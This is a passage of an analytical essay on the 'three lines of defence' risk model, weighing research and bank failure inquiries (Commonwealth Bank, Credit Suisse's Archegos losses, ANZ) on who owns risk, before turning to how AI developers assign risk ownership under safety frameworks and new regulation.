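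This seems to count against the defenders' claim that the model tells managers they own their risks, although people can own a risk without knowing the term for it. A head of lending who has never heard of the three lines, for example, may still check tax records because she expects to answer for the losses. For *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed 19 people in financial services, nine from the first line and ten from the second. Many in the front line said they had managed risk in much the same way before their firm adopted the model, and that only the labels were new.

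Zhivitskaya also viewed the front line from the risk department's perspective. She worked for risk managers in both firms, and her listed interviewees came almost entirely from risk, audit and boards of directors. She acknowledged that she was studying how people described their jobs, not whether the descriptions were accurate. Her work is good evidence that the model's vocabulary had not reached the front line, but it provides little evidence of how responsible front-line staff felt.

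Even people who know the vocabulary use it in different ways. Mabwe, Ring and Webb, in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, found no common understanding of the model and recommended organising the lines around roles and functions. HSBC has done something similar, according to Risk.net's *The three lines of defence*, by assigning responsibilities based on the process a person oversees rather than the division they work in. The bank separates the people who own a risk from those who own the controls on it, and a third group of business managers helps assess the controls. Two further roles belong to the second line.

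In the loan example, the head of lending might own the risk of forged tax records while a manager in operations owns the document check. This division would make it easier to identify who was responsible after a failure, but it would not show whether either of them had been careful.

### Respect for risk staff and ownership of risk

Soin and colleagues found that firms were encouraging front-line staff to take more ownership of risk. Some interviewees described collaboration between the front line and the second line, while others described conflicts in which the front line had more power because it brought in the revenue. In many cases, though, risk managers' views carried equal weight, and ignoring them had consequences.

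Soin and colleagues report that front-line staff were taking more ownership of risk while risk staff were gaining respect. This counts against moral hazard between the lines, where a capable risk department makes managers careless, but only weakly, because firms were also changing how they paid people. They had capped bonuses, deferred part of them, and given themselves the right to claw them back after losses. Front-line staff may have taken more ownership because carelessness could now reduce their pay, and they might have done so even without a stronger second line.

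Lim, Woods and colleagues (2017), in *The paradoxes of risk management in the banking sector*, were more pessimistic. They found that traders and investment staff still dominated the people who were supposed to control them, even though regulators had tried to make risk functions more independent. The two studies may differ because they covered different kinds of firm, or because the balance of power shifted in the time between them.

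Practitioners are divided too. Supporters of the model told Risk.net that traders and salespeople had become less likely to brush off the risk department's questions by saying that compliance was someone else's job. Edward Sankey, a former chair of the Institute of Operational Risk, disagreed. He said that first-line managers often feel that compliance work does not motivate their staff, and are "inclined to let line two pick up the slack". His remark clearly describes abdication, and it also suggests moral hazard, since managers could hardly leave the work to a second line that did not exist. But it is one experienced person's impression. Many senior risk managers privately credited regulators' enormous fines, more than the three lines, for any improvement in culture.

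One of Zhivitskaya's interviews shows how a manager could come to rely on a checker. An employee who oversaw financial models at the insurer said that the risk department told business units where to improve and, if it was not satisfied, could insist that they "come back with their corrected homework". A unit that expects this might hand in careless work and wait for the corrections, or it might learn from them and make fewer mistakes next time. The insurer could find out which by counting the faults in each unit's first submissions over several years. A falling number would mean the unit was learning, while the same faults recurring would probably mean it was leaving the work to the risk department.

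The investment bank tried to keep its two lines closer together by having some risk staff sit on the trading floor. Those in the central department were supposed to spend time there every week, but most of the people Zhivitskaya interviewed said this did not always happen. A bank's second line can therefore challenge traders less regularly than the traders, or a researcher reading the bank's organisation chart, would expect.

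### Differences between units of the same bank

Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common an attitude is. *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2018) reports a survey of bank employees about their firm's arrangements for controlling risk, its risk culture, and how people behaved. The project began with three large banks and had covered 113 of their business units by the time of an interim report, *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* (2014).

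Employees generally thought their bank's risk structures were effective, except for pay. Their doubts about pay support critics who say that owners of risk have too little reason to manage it. Staff who rated both the structures and the culture highly also reported more desirable behaviour and less undesirable behaviour. If good structures generally made people careless, we would expect the opposite. However, employees who like where they work may answer every question favourably, which could explain part of the link.

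Risk culture varied between business units as well as between banks and countries. Units of one bank usually share a board, a rulebook and a central risk department, so the three lines cannot easily explain why one unit takes risk more seriously than another. Differences in local managers, pay and type of business are more likely explanations. If the heads of lending and credit cards work under the same risk department and only one of them is careful, abolishing the department is unlikely to make the other manager careful.

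Senior leaders viewed risk culture more favourably than staff in general did. This calls for caution about the other interview studies, including the Australian research on executive accountability, which relied heavily on senior people. An executive who says that managers have begun to take ownership of risk may be describing what she has asked them to do.

### Strong risk functions and smaller losses

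Statistical studies avoid relying on overly favourable opinions by measuring losses. The best known, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), covers 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks), which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli read the companies' annual filings and built an index of the strength of each risk function from six facts:

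- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They compared the index with tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the typical company. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with a stronger risk function in one year had lower tail risk in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. For the typical company, that would mean an average fall of 4.1% to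 4.4% on the worst days instead of 4.7%.

The larger estimate comes from comparing each company with itself over time, so permanent cultural differences between cautious and aggressive banks cannot explain it. But a bank might become more cautious after a scare, then cut its risks and promote its chief risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli thought this happened and was very difficult to separate from a real effect of the risk function. Their further tests suggested these shifts could not explain the whole result.

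One study found that the companies that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any more than other companies did. This suggests that some banks habitually take large risks and give their risk staff little standing. In such a bank, a weak second line may result from the managers' attitude to risk rather than cause it.

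Even if strong risk functions do reduce tail risk, the study cannot show how, because all six facts in the index concern the top of the company rather than what a lending manager does before she sends off a proposal. In one test that came closer to business decisions, Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether companies with stronger risk functions before the crisis held fewer risky mortgage-backed securities during it. They appeared to, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest companies.

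They also cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues that is closer to the loan example. Lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' total pay had fewer defaults on the mortgages they made. A powerful risk manager may make loan officers more careful, or could equally reject more of their bad loans. The default rates don't show which, because every mortgage made had already passed both the loan officer's check and the risk manager's.

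### When the law required more oversight

Banks choose how strong to make their risk functions, so researchers want to study cases where someone else makes that choice. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues use the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that followed the financial crisis, as such a case. The Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

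Some banks already met these requirements when the law passed in 2010, and others had to change. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study that compared how risk changed in the two groups, using data from 2005 to 2018. Both groups faced the rest of the law, so its other rules should not have distorted the comparison much. The study also compared banks a little above the $10 billion threshold with banks a little below it. There were too few banks near $50 billion to do the same for chief risk officers.

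The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, using several measures of risk, including share-price swings and bad loans. Risk was significantly lower under the new oversight in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the remaining 83%. They concluded that requiring a risk committee and a chief risk officer had no effect on bank risk.

They had considered beforehand that oversight might increase risk, since having a risk committee might give an overly cautious bank the confidence to take more. This resembles moral hazard, though it could also be good business. The 14% is weak evidence that this happened, because the 120 analyses reused the same banks and many of the same figures, so they are far from 120 separate tests.

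An earlier version of the work, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), reported strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, although the committees and risk officers did not cause the fall. Drexel University, where Daniel works, likewise reports that banks' increased focus on risk was unrelated to these requirements. Someone who studied one bank before and after it appointed a chief risk officer could easily have credited the officer with an improvement that was happening anyway.

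These results contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's less than they seem to. A bank that chooses to pay its chief risk officer well probably intends to listen to him, while a bank that appoints one to comply with the law may not. A board committee also oversees staff from a distance. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, it met about five times a year, which is unlikely to change how anyone checks a tax record.

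Oversight that reaches the business directly may matter more. In the doctoral thesis *Risk Governance*, Gontarek (2017) found that American bank holding companies whose boards had approved a risk appetite had lower loan losses, whereas requiring a risk committee made little difference. Banks base a lending division's limits on their risk appetite, so this fits the idea that managers respond to rules about their own decisions. Again, though, more careful banks may have adopted the practice earlier.

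Losses are also an unreliable measure of how careful managers are. In the numerical model, the residual risk could stay the same or even fall while the head of lending made much less effort. The Dodd-Frank result could therefore mean that oversight changed nobody's behaviour, or that careless managers cancelled out the benefits of useful oversight. Ellul and Yerramilli's result is compatible with managers becoming either more or less careful.

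### Managers' views after an audit

Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, came closer to studying individual managers. They compared internally audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company, and asked the head of each unit how its risk and performance had changed. Heads of audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance. Using units from one company strengthens the comparison, because both groups have the same board and face the same events.

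The managers rated themselves, which is a weakness. An audit may have led them to fix their controls, which would have reduced the risk. But a manager who has just passed an audit may also feel safer without having changed anything, which is the false sense of security the parliamentary commission complained about. The ratings would be the same in either case, but a researcher could tell the two apart by testing the controls in both groups of units a year later.

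Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, used a measure that does not depend on managers' opinions of their own units. Companies with better internal audit were less likely to have had management misconduct, even after he controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. This suggests that being watched makes some managers behave better, although well-run companies may simply have both good auditors and honest managers. Misconduct is also much rarer than carelessness, and a head of lending who would never falsify a report might still skim a default estimate because she knew somebody else would read it.

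Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi looked beyond banks, using a survey of firms among Denmark's 500 largest. They found that formal risk management brought benefits only when a firm also put basic effort into making strategy, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Risky Business*. This suggests that risk departments add to managers' own thinking but cannot replace it. However, the survey concerned company-wide results, so it does not show whether managers think less once they have a risk department.

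Some recent research on the three lines concerns how the second and third lines, which check managers' work, work with each other. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026), for instance, is a survey-based report on the boundary between them and on how they can collaborate while remaining independent.

### How to measure a manager's care

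None of these researchers measured how carefully managers checked their own work before and after their bank added a second line. To do so, they would have to examine the work before the risk department reviewed it. A bank could keep the first version of every loan application, and an outside team could check the tax records in a random sample. The team would need to keep its results from the loan officers, who would otherwise have another checker to rely on.

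The amount of second-line review would also have to vary for reasons unrelated to the loans. A bank could assign its loan officers by lottery to two equal groups, telling one that risk staff would review 80% of their applications and the other that they would review 20%. The bank would then review at those rates, so it wouldn't have to deceive anyone. If there is moral hazard, the officers who expect more review should submit more flawed applications.

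Such a study could be fairly small if the effect were large. In the numerical model, adding a department that caught half of all flaws raised the share of flawed proposals from 4% to 12%. A researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with about 180 applications in each group. If the share rose only from 4% to 6%, each group would need about 1,900 applications. Both numbers would be higher in practice because one officer's applications tend to resemble each other. The bank would also need dozens of officers in each group.

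To learn why officers became less careful, the researcher could ask them beforehand what share of flaws they expected the risk department to catch. The bank could also tell some officers that the department's approval would not protect them if a loan went wrong. If those officers stayed careful while the others did not, the main problem would be shared blame. If both groups became less careful by the same amount, officers would more likely be relying on the department to find their mistakes. The study should last at least two or three years, since officers may need time to learn how good the department is and whether its approval protects them. It should also record the flaws that remain after review, because a bank might sensibly accept less careful officers if its customers and shareholders ended up safer.

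An experiment on loan officers would leave out the head of lending, who may design only one or two new products a year. To study managers at her level, researchers will probably have to wait for a change in the rules. The American proposal to exempt 30 of the 38 largest banks from detailed standards on the three lines could provide one, if regulators adopt it and some of those banks then reduce their second line. But the eight banks still covered would be a poor comparison because they are much larger. The exempt banks that reduce their second line might also be those whose managers were already the least careful.

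## What inquiries into bank failures found about risk ownership

Investigators can't run experiments on a bank's managers after a failure, but they can read emails, minutes and audit reports that researchers rarely see. Their findings are mainly evidence on whether the fault lies in the design of the three lines or in how firms apply it. Unusually detailed accounts are available for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Credit Suisse and the Australian bank ANZ, some of them published by the banks themselves.

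### Risks without owners at Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 the regulator APRA announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, after a series of scandals. The bank had charged customers for financial advice they never received, mis-sold credit card insurance, and used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, was also suing the bank for breaking money-laundering rules.

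*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) was based on about six months of interviews, a staff survey and a study of board and committee papers. It concentrated on operational, compliance and conduct risks. The inquiry team included consultants from Oliver Wyman, which had defended the three lines model in 2015, so the team was not entirely detached from the debate about the model.

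They called the three lines a relatively simple model that the bank had failed to implement effectively despite several attempts. On paper, the first line owned its risks. In December 2015 APRA had told the bank to make sure business managers clearly understood their duties for operational risk. More than two years later, the bank admitted to the inquiry that weak first-line ownership was still a problem.

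In some units, second-line staff were doing the first line's work. In home lending, they reviewed files, verified information and made credit decisions. Laker and colleagues said this practice blurred accountability and left risk staff less time to challenge the business. In 2015, APRA had also seen no strong challenge from risk staff.

The risk staff had also made the first line's job harder. Their how-to guide for operational risk was 119 pages long, and the bank conceded that business units found its complicated policies difficult to apply. One interviewee said that new policies were "thrown out there". Two of the bank's five main measures of operational and compliance risk tracked how promptly staff recorded incidents or notified regulators, so they were poor measures of how much risk the bank was running. People in the bank saw risk management as a low-priority "administrative task".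 Managers who think of risk as another department's paperwork are unlikely to feel that they own it. The critics therefore have a point here, because the way a second line works can discourage ownership even if nobody relies on it to catch mistakes.

Some of the bank's systems had no clear owner. In 2006 the bank introduced a system to record collateral, the property and other security behind its loans. Internal auditors found in December 2014 that nobody had ever identified a business owner for it. Departments still disagreed in 2015 about who owned it, and the chief executive eventually had to name two managers as jointly accountable. In September 2017 the auditors found that a system for monitoring credit exposure on derivatives had no clear owner either.

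These systems dealt with credit risk, which defenders of the three lines cite as a risk that banks manage well. An unowned database shows that ownership can be unclear for credit risk too, although it does not prove that anybody lent carelessly.

### Executives who pointed to the second line

The inquiry's chapter on accountability gives the best evidence of how senior people at the bank thought about the three lines of defence. Between 2014 and 2016, several heads of business divisions were seriously concerned about money-laundering controls in their own units. Internal audit completed three "Red"-rated reports on the subject, but the executive committee did not respond collectively until March 2016.

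One executive told the inquiry that a second-line team was accountable for compliance with the money-laundering rules because it was running the project to comply with them. Under the bank's own version of the three lines, the business units were accountable. In an email exchange that shows similar confusion, one senior executive doubted that a colleague had felt accountable for money-laundering risk in a business unit "all those years". The reply was that the colleague had not been accountable, and that it "has been your accountability, under advice from Risk".

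In August 2016, after a Red audit, another senior leader objected to punishing people in the business, arguing that "audit is one of our lines of defence" and that no incident had occurred. The leader named a senior person in the second line as the one to hold accountable.

In effect, this leader thought that a flaw the auditors had caught should have no consequences for the business, which is what makes the manager in the numerical model careless. The message is good evidence that managers can use the three lines as an excuse. But the leader wrote it after the audit, so it doesn't show that expecting an audit had made anyone less careful.

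The bank seldom cut senior managers' pay after such failures. In September 2017 its bonus review committee considered a project where, according to the analysis it received, "no one person or team could be held accountable" because the processes were so complex. The committee decided to stop accepting complexity as an explanation, because accepting it would leave nobody accountable for many of the bank's key processes. The bank's New Zealand subsidiary had been stricter. After a risk failure, the subsidiary cut the responsible general manager's bonus to zero. It also reduced the pay of its chief executive, its chief risk officer and people who could have spotted the problem earlier.

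Commonwealth Bank's main problem was unclear ownership, as the orphaned systems and the money-laundering emails show. The bank also neglected known problems with its credit card insurance. It noted them in 2013 and its auditors identified mis-selling in 2015, but it did not announce the product's withdrawal until March 2018, because division heads disagreed and the executive committee had no power to decide. There is less evidence that managers were careless because they relied on another line, and most of it is executives pointing to the second line after something had gone wrong.

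### How the bank moved work back to the first line

Commonwealth Bank had begun fixing its three lines of defence before the inquiry started. In the first half of 2017 it wrote principles for what it called its "Three Lines of Accountability" and tried them out in home lending. In February 2018 it moved activities and staff from the second-line risk team that served its retail bank to the first line. The risk team became much smaller, and those who remained were supposed to review, challenge and advise.

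Laker and colleagues endorsed this approach. In Recommendation 9, they told the bank to embed the approach's principles and make sure that "business units take primary ownership of risk management". They also wanted risk officers in the business units to be independent enough to challenge their colleagues, and the second line to oversee major changes more closely. To settle arguments like the ones executives had been having, they wrote that involving the second or third line does not reduce an executive's accountability.

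Commonwealth Bank accepted all 35 of the inquiry's recommendations. APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement and accepted a legally enforceable undertaking from it to make the changes (APRA, 2018). APRA halved the extra requirement in November 2020 and removed the rest in September 2022, after checking for itself that the changes would last (APRA, 2022).

A later review by Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM, reached the same conclusion. The *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026), completed in January, found that the bank had sustained its gains and continued to improve in all 15 areas examined, including the three lines. The bank commissioned the review, and Promontory was partly checking its own work because it had declared the repairs complete in 2021. Its staff relied on information from the bank, held meetings there in November and December 2025, and observed several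 risk committees. They wrote that people should judge the bank by outcomes, especially for customers, but their published summary contains no figures on complaints, breaches or losses.

APRA's decision in 2022 is better evidence, since APRA didn't work for the bank and could have kept the extra capital requirement. Given both reviews, the bank's managers probably now know which risks they own. It is harder to tell whether they check their work more carefully than they did in 2015.

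### What 36 institutions said about themselves

After the inquiry, APRA asked the boards of 36 of the country's largest banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against its findings. This was a broader group than banks that had just suffered a scandal. *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (APRA, 2019) summarises their responses. Many reported trouble applying the three lines consistently, with roles especially blurred between the first and second lines. Most wrote that the first line had not taken ownership of risk, which led the second line to do the work instead.

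Most of these institutions described managers who were careless before the risk department came in. If moral hazard were the cause, the carelessness would have come afterwards. The managers' carelessness and the risk department's involvement could reinforce each other, because once risk staff are checking tax records, the head of lending has little reason to hire her own checkers.

None of this establishes what happened first. The institutions were describing their own histories, and APRA thought many did not yet understand what had caused their weaknesses. They had also been asked to compare themselves with Commonwealth Bank, which probably led them to look for the same faults, and a few treated the exercise as box-ticking.

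There is some reason to believe the institutions' admissions, because admitting weaknesses could be expensive. National Australia Bank had to hold an extra A$500 million of capital because of weaknesses it reported in its self-assessment. The institutions were less critical of their own boards and senior leaders, which APRA suspected was a blind spot. They reported that senior executives' duties were fairly well defined, which banks attributed partly to Australia's new accountability law, but that responsibilities were less clear at lower levels.

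### Credit Suisse and the breaches everybody knew about

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 on a single client, Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. Archegos had made very large bets on a few shares, mostly through swaps, which are contracts that pay out according to a share's price without the client buying the share. When the prices fell in March, Archegos could not cover its losses.

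The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) for a committee of the bank's directors. Investigators conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records, so the report gives an unusually clear view of who knew what.

Clients of this kind put up margin, a deposit that protects the bank if they default. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. The bank also set two limits on its risk from Archegos. The first was $20 million for potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose in a default, excluding the least likely outcomes. By August 2020 that exposure was close to $530 million. The second limit was $250 million for the estimated loss in a simulated market crash, which had reached around $800 million by the same month.

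The report describes the following groups as knowing that Archegos had become dangerous:

| Group | How they knew | What the bank expected of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Services Risk, the business's own risk staff (first line) | Monitored the client against its limits | Set margins and keep the client within limits | Asked for less margin than the bank could have demanded |
| The two heads of Prime Services (first line) | Regular reports | Manage the business and its risks | Neither believed that he "owned" the American swaps business |
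| Credit Risk Management (second line) | Set the limits and reviewed the client | Challenge the business | Junior staff raised the alarm, but their seniors accepted delays |
| Senior executives on the committee that reviewed risky clients | Discussions in September 2020 and March 2021 | Order remedies and alert their superiors | Imposed no deadline for ending the breaches and told nobody above them |

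The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the default. The chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated" (Fortune, 2021). Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units responsible for monitoring such risks, some of which were parts of others.

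The investigators describe a business that argued with the second line and usually won, rather than one that relaxed because it trusted the second line. In August 2020 the business urged the risk staff to judge Archegos by a milder scenario, "Bad Week", instead of a severe crash. The risk staff agreed, but even under that scenario Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. In January 2021 credit risk staff lowered the client's credit rating, but they also recommended more than doubling its limit on potential exposure and doubled its scenario limit.

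The following month they suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion of margin. The business refused because this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and eventually got $500 million, largely by reclassifying money that the bank already held. Around this time the head of Prime Services Risk learned that applying the margin rules for Archegos's other trades to its swaps would require an extra $3 billion. The investigators saw no evidence that he told the second line. He had an analyst design looser rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal. Between 11 and 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion of spare margin to Archegos, with approval from risk staff in both lines.

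This was mainly a case of neglected ownership. The business knew about the breaches and had the contractual right to demand more margin, but did not want to lose the client. Ownership was also partly unclear, since each of the two heads of Prime Services thought the American swaps were not his to manage.

The traders disclaimed responsibility for credit risk, skipped the credit checks they should have made before trading, and relied entirely on Prime Services Risk, a control team within the first line. That team had become a weaker checker after its head died unexpectedly in February 2020 and the bank replaced him with a salesman who had looked after the Archegos account for years. A credit risk analyst in the second line warned his supervisor that a salesperson who was still learning the role was running the team. The traders' behaviour supports FMSB's warning that control teams inside a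 business can dilute responsibility, and it is the closest thing in these cases to moral hazard. It also suggests that subdividing the first line, as the Basel Committee encouraged complex banks to do, can create the problem that critics attribute to the second line.

The investigators agreed with the model's defenders about where the fault lay. They wrote that the bank had a structure of risk controls, that its systems had identified the danger, and that responsibility for losses ultimately lay with the business. Their findings should be read with some caution because they were working for directors who had overseen that structure. But the record of breaches supports them, and so does the bank's decision to punish people in both the business and the risk function. It ousted nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay. BNN Bloomberg put the total number punished at 23.

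### ANZ and the problem that somebody else would fix

In April 2025 APRA (2025) raised the extra capital requirement for ANZ, one of Australia's four largest banks, from A$750 million to A$1 billion because of persistent weaknesses in how the bank managed operational and compliance risks. APRA also accepted a court-enforceable undertaking that required ANZ to find out why the weaknesses had lasted. According to Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2025), ANZ had first identified them in its 2018 self-assessment.

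ANZ's *Root Cause Analysis Summary* (2025) gives the main findings of an independent expert who examined evidence from 2018 to 2025. Employees tended to "stay in their own lane" and assume that someone else would deal with problems outside it. Many saw risk management as separate from their own responsibilities. The bank had told staff that "Risk is everyone's business", which in some instances led to nobody being held accountable. The bank had at least four different kinds of first-line control team, and second-line staff sometimes did first-line work.

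Some risks had a named owner, but the owner could not always see the whole process. In the loan example, the head of lending might officially own the risk of forged tax records but have no access to the operations team's results. She would understand her duty and take it seriously, so a bank that punished her would be punishing the wrong person.

ANZ is mostly a case of unclear ownership. People who believe that someone else will fix a problem could be relying on the second line, or just as easily on a colleague in another division. Darley and Latané's bystanders behaved in much the same way.

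In a separate review of ANZ's trading business, Oliver Wyman came closer to blaming the three lines model. It found that the business had implemented the model in a way that left roles unclear between the first and second lines. According to a passage quoted in Banking Day, this had "diminished front line non-financial risk management accountability". Critics of the model can fairly cite this finding, because the consultants did not object to the model in general. But the finding concerns ANZ's implementation, and the consultants attributed the weaker accountability to confusion over roles, not to traders becoming careless because they trusted the risk department.

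### Why failures alone are a poor guide

Inquiries usually begin with a failure and work backwards, which makes it easy to mistake a common fault for a cause. Suppose 80 out of 100 banks have blurred ownership of risk, and ten of the 100 suffer a disaster. Even if blurred ownership made no difference, investigators would expect to find it in about eight of the ten. They would describe it in detail in each report, and readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had caused most of the disasters.

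Most of the institutions behind the 36 self-assessments reported weak first-line ownership of risk. If the weakness is that common, finding it at Commonwealth Bank or ANZ does little to explain why those banks got into more trouble than others. It might still do harm everywhere, but showing that would require comparing banks that have the problem with banks that do not.

Investigators also know the outcome. The breaches of the potential exposure limit at Credit Suisse look like an obvious warning now, but at the time risk staff in both lines distrusted the figures because the bank had recently changed how it calculated them. They had less excuse for ignoring the other limit. People asked to investigate governance, accountability and culture, as Laker and colleagues were, will also tend to explain a failure in those terms.

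Laker and colleagues quote the OCC's observation that banks whose business leaders saw themselves as accountable for their own risks "fared better in the crisis" of 2008 than banks where several units shared the accountability. This comparison of better and worse performers supports clear first-line ownership. But the quoted passage gives no figures, and leaders of banks that did well may have been more willing to claim responsibility.

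Archegos dealt with several large banks at once, and Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Most large banks use the three lines, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the difference. How much margin each bank demanded and how quickly it acted probably mattered more.

### Design or application?

Commonwealth Bank provides the strongest evidence in these cases for defenders of the three lines model. The bank kept the three lines, returned first-line work to the business and persuaded a demanding regulator that ownership had improved. It should not have been able to do this if the model made it impossible for managers to own risk.

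The comparison with ANZ supports the same conclusion. Both banks had the same regulator, were subject to the same accountability law, gave their divisions a lot of independence and knew about their weaknesses by 2018. Commonwealth Bank satisfied APRA in four years, whereas APRA concluded in 2025 that ANZ's existing programme would not be enough. Both used the three lines, so the difference cannot be due to the model. Two banks are too few to be sure of the cause, and Commonwealth Bank may have had a stronger reason to hurry because it faced the full A$1 billion requirement from the start, while ANZ's began at A$500 million in 2019 and grew in steps.

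A critic could argue from the same history that a model that needs so much outside pressure to work has a weakness, even if each bank's failure to apply it was avoidable. Commonwealth Bank tried several times before 2017 to embed the model but managed it only partially. Embedding it then took a public inquiry, new leadership, the extra capital requirement and 13 reports by an outside reviewer. Westpac completed its own repair programme only in October 2025, nearly five years after agreeing to it, according to APRA (2025). ANZ expects its new plan to take three to four years, and ANZ (2026) announced the first progress report on it in May.

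Too many things also changed at once during the repair to tell which of them mattered. The bank moved staff between lines, simplified its policies and strengthened the risk officers who remained. Its board cut executives' pay over the money-laundering case, and the new accountability law took effect two months after the inquiry's report. Any of these changes could have made managers more attentive to their risks, and some would have done so even if the bank had divided the work between the lines differently.

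Home lending could have provided a clearer test, because second-line staff stopped verifying the lending teams' files. The bank could have counted errors in the teams' own work before and after the change, ideally in branches that changed at different times. None of the published reviews includes such a count.

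## Who owns risk on paper inside AI companies

Everyone agrees that a bank's head of lending belongs in the first line, but the companies that build the most capable AI models have not settled whether the people who train a model own the risks it creates. Since 2023 many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to find and control catastrophic risks. Most of the frameworks are clearer about how the company will decide whether to release a model than about who owns the risk.

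### Where an AI developer's staff would sit

Schuett's 2022 article was the first detailed proposal for applying the three lines to AI developers. At the time, neither the large technology companies nor smaller research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind appeared to have adopted the model.

In his version, the first line consists of the people who do the research and build the products. At a research lab, the people responsible at the lowest level are research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects. At a large technology company, they are the managers of each AI product. If the AI is only one part of a product, whoever leads the work on that part is responsible, so the research lead for WaveNet, a speech system, would be responsible for WaveNet's risks inside Google Assistant. Above them are the managers of broader areas, and then an executive such as the chief scientific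 officer or the chief technology officer.

A research lead is therefore in much the same position as the head of lending. If her new model might help people break into computer systems, she would have to identify that danger, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and reduce it, perhaps by limiting who can use the model.

Risk managers and lawyers make up the second line, and a chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process. Lawyers belong there if they advise, but Schuett places them in the first line if they can decide how the company complies. Internal audit is the third line. Most large technology companies already had internal auditors, but the auditors often neglected the harm that AI could do to society. Research labs usually had none and would have to give the job to at least one person.

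Schuett also warned about three ways a company could weaken responsibility while trying to organise it. One is to split the top first-line job between two or more executives, which can dilute responsibility, as happened with the two heads of Prime Services at Credit Suisse.

Another option is to set up a new risk team just for AI. Schuett thought this could diffuse responsibility, and preferred that large companies expand the duties of their existing risk team. This warning applies less to research labs, which mostly had no risk team already.

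His last warning is that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, although they have the expertise for second-line work. On balance he advised against giving them that wider duty, but he suggested workshops to make them aware of it if a company did. He offered no survey or interviews to support his claim about how these teams see their role, and it may be less true now that some companies have built their frameworks around them. If it is still true anywhere, a research lead could assume that the safety team is managing a risk that the team believes it is only studying.

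### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company can show that it complies by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) separates four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and assurance. These correspond roughly to the board, the first line, the second line and internal audit.

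The code's division of responsibilities is closer to the three lines than anything the companies had written for themselves. It treats owning a risk and supporting its owner as different jobs, so a company that gave both to its safety team would be combining roles the code separates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

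A signatory also has to make the owner's job possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the chapter. The template's part on risk responsibility covers defining duties, allocating resources and maintaining a healthy risk culture. ANZ's experience shows why resources matter, since some of its risk owners could not see the whole process they were supposed to control.

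California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers models they use internally as well as those they release. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

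This could give companies a reason to be vague about ownership. If a company's framework says its head of research owns the risk of cyberattacks, and she leaves the whole matter to the safety team, the company has arguably broken its framework. A competitor that named nobody would not be in breach, even if its head of research were just as careless. The fine also falls on the company, whereas the British regime for banks lets regulators punish the executive.

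### What the companies have written

Three leading developers published or revised documents on the subject in the middle of 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and xAI (2026) issued a new framework at the end of June. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. OpenAI (2026) said then that its *Preparedness Framework*, which describes its own approach to severe risks, was still the foundation of that approach.

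| Company | Who is responsible | Who decides on release | Stated duty for the teams that train models |
|---|---|---|---|
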